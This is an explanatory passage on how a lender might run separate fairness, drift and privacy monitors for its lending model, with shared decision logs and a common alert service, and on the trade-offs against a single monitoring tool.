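The lender can use several monitors instead of one program that computes everything. In their 2025 review, Naveed and colleagues note that a monitor can cover one or several aspects of a system, and larger systems may have several monitors. FairMon specialises in fairness, but it can read data from different sources and pass its results to other software. Shergadwala and colleagues note that a monitor can often work from a model's logs without running the model, which makes it easier for several monitors to share the same records.

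The lender could organise its monitoring as follows:

1. The lending software writes one record for each decision, with a code number, the time and the model version.
2. Each monitor reads only the fields it needs. The fairness monitor gets the applicant's sex, but the drift monitor doesn't.
3. Each monitor works at its own pace and sends its results to a shared alert service.
4. The alert service divides the permitted false alarms among the checks and groups alerts that concern the same model version.

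This limits access to sensitive data and lets the lender replace one monitor without rebuilding the others. If a supplier closed its drift monitor to new customers, as Amazon did, the fairness monitor would be unaffected. The monitors could also run on the lender's computers. An interviewee told Shergadwala and colleagues that clients who use an outside monitoring service have to send it their data, which creates a privacy problem.

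But the engineers would still have to maintain several tools, which was a common complaint in the survey of practitioners. Sharing only alerts would also leave some questions unanswered, such as whether the lender's model exposes women's data more than men's. To answer that, the lender would have to match each training record's privacy score with the person's sex. The privacy monitor could send its scores to the fairness monitor, which already has the data on sex and could return just the average for each group.

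The alert service would also need the size of each change and its margin of error, not just a yes or no from each monitor, so that it could combine weak evidence from several checks. Naveed and colleagues have not compared one monitor with a set of specialised ones, so their case for a single tool is based on convenience. For a lender that already has a good fairness monitor, connecting it to a shared alert service looks like a cheaper first step than replacing it.
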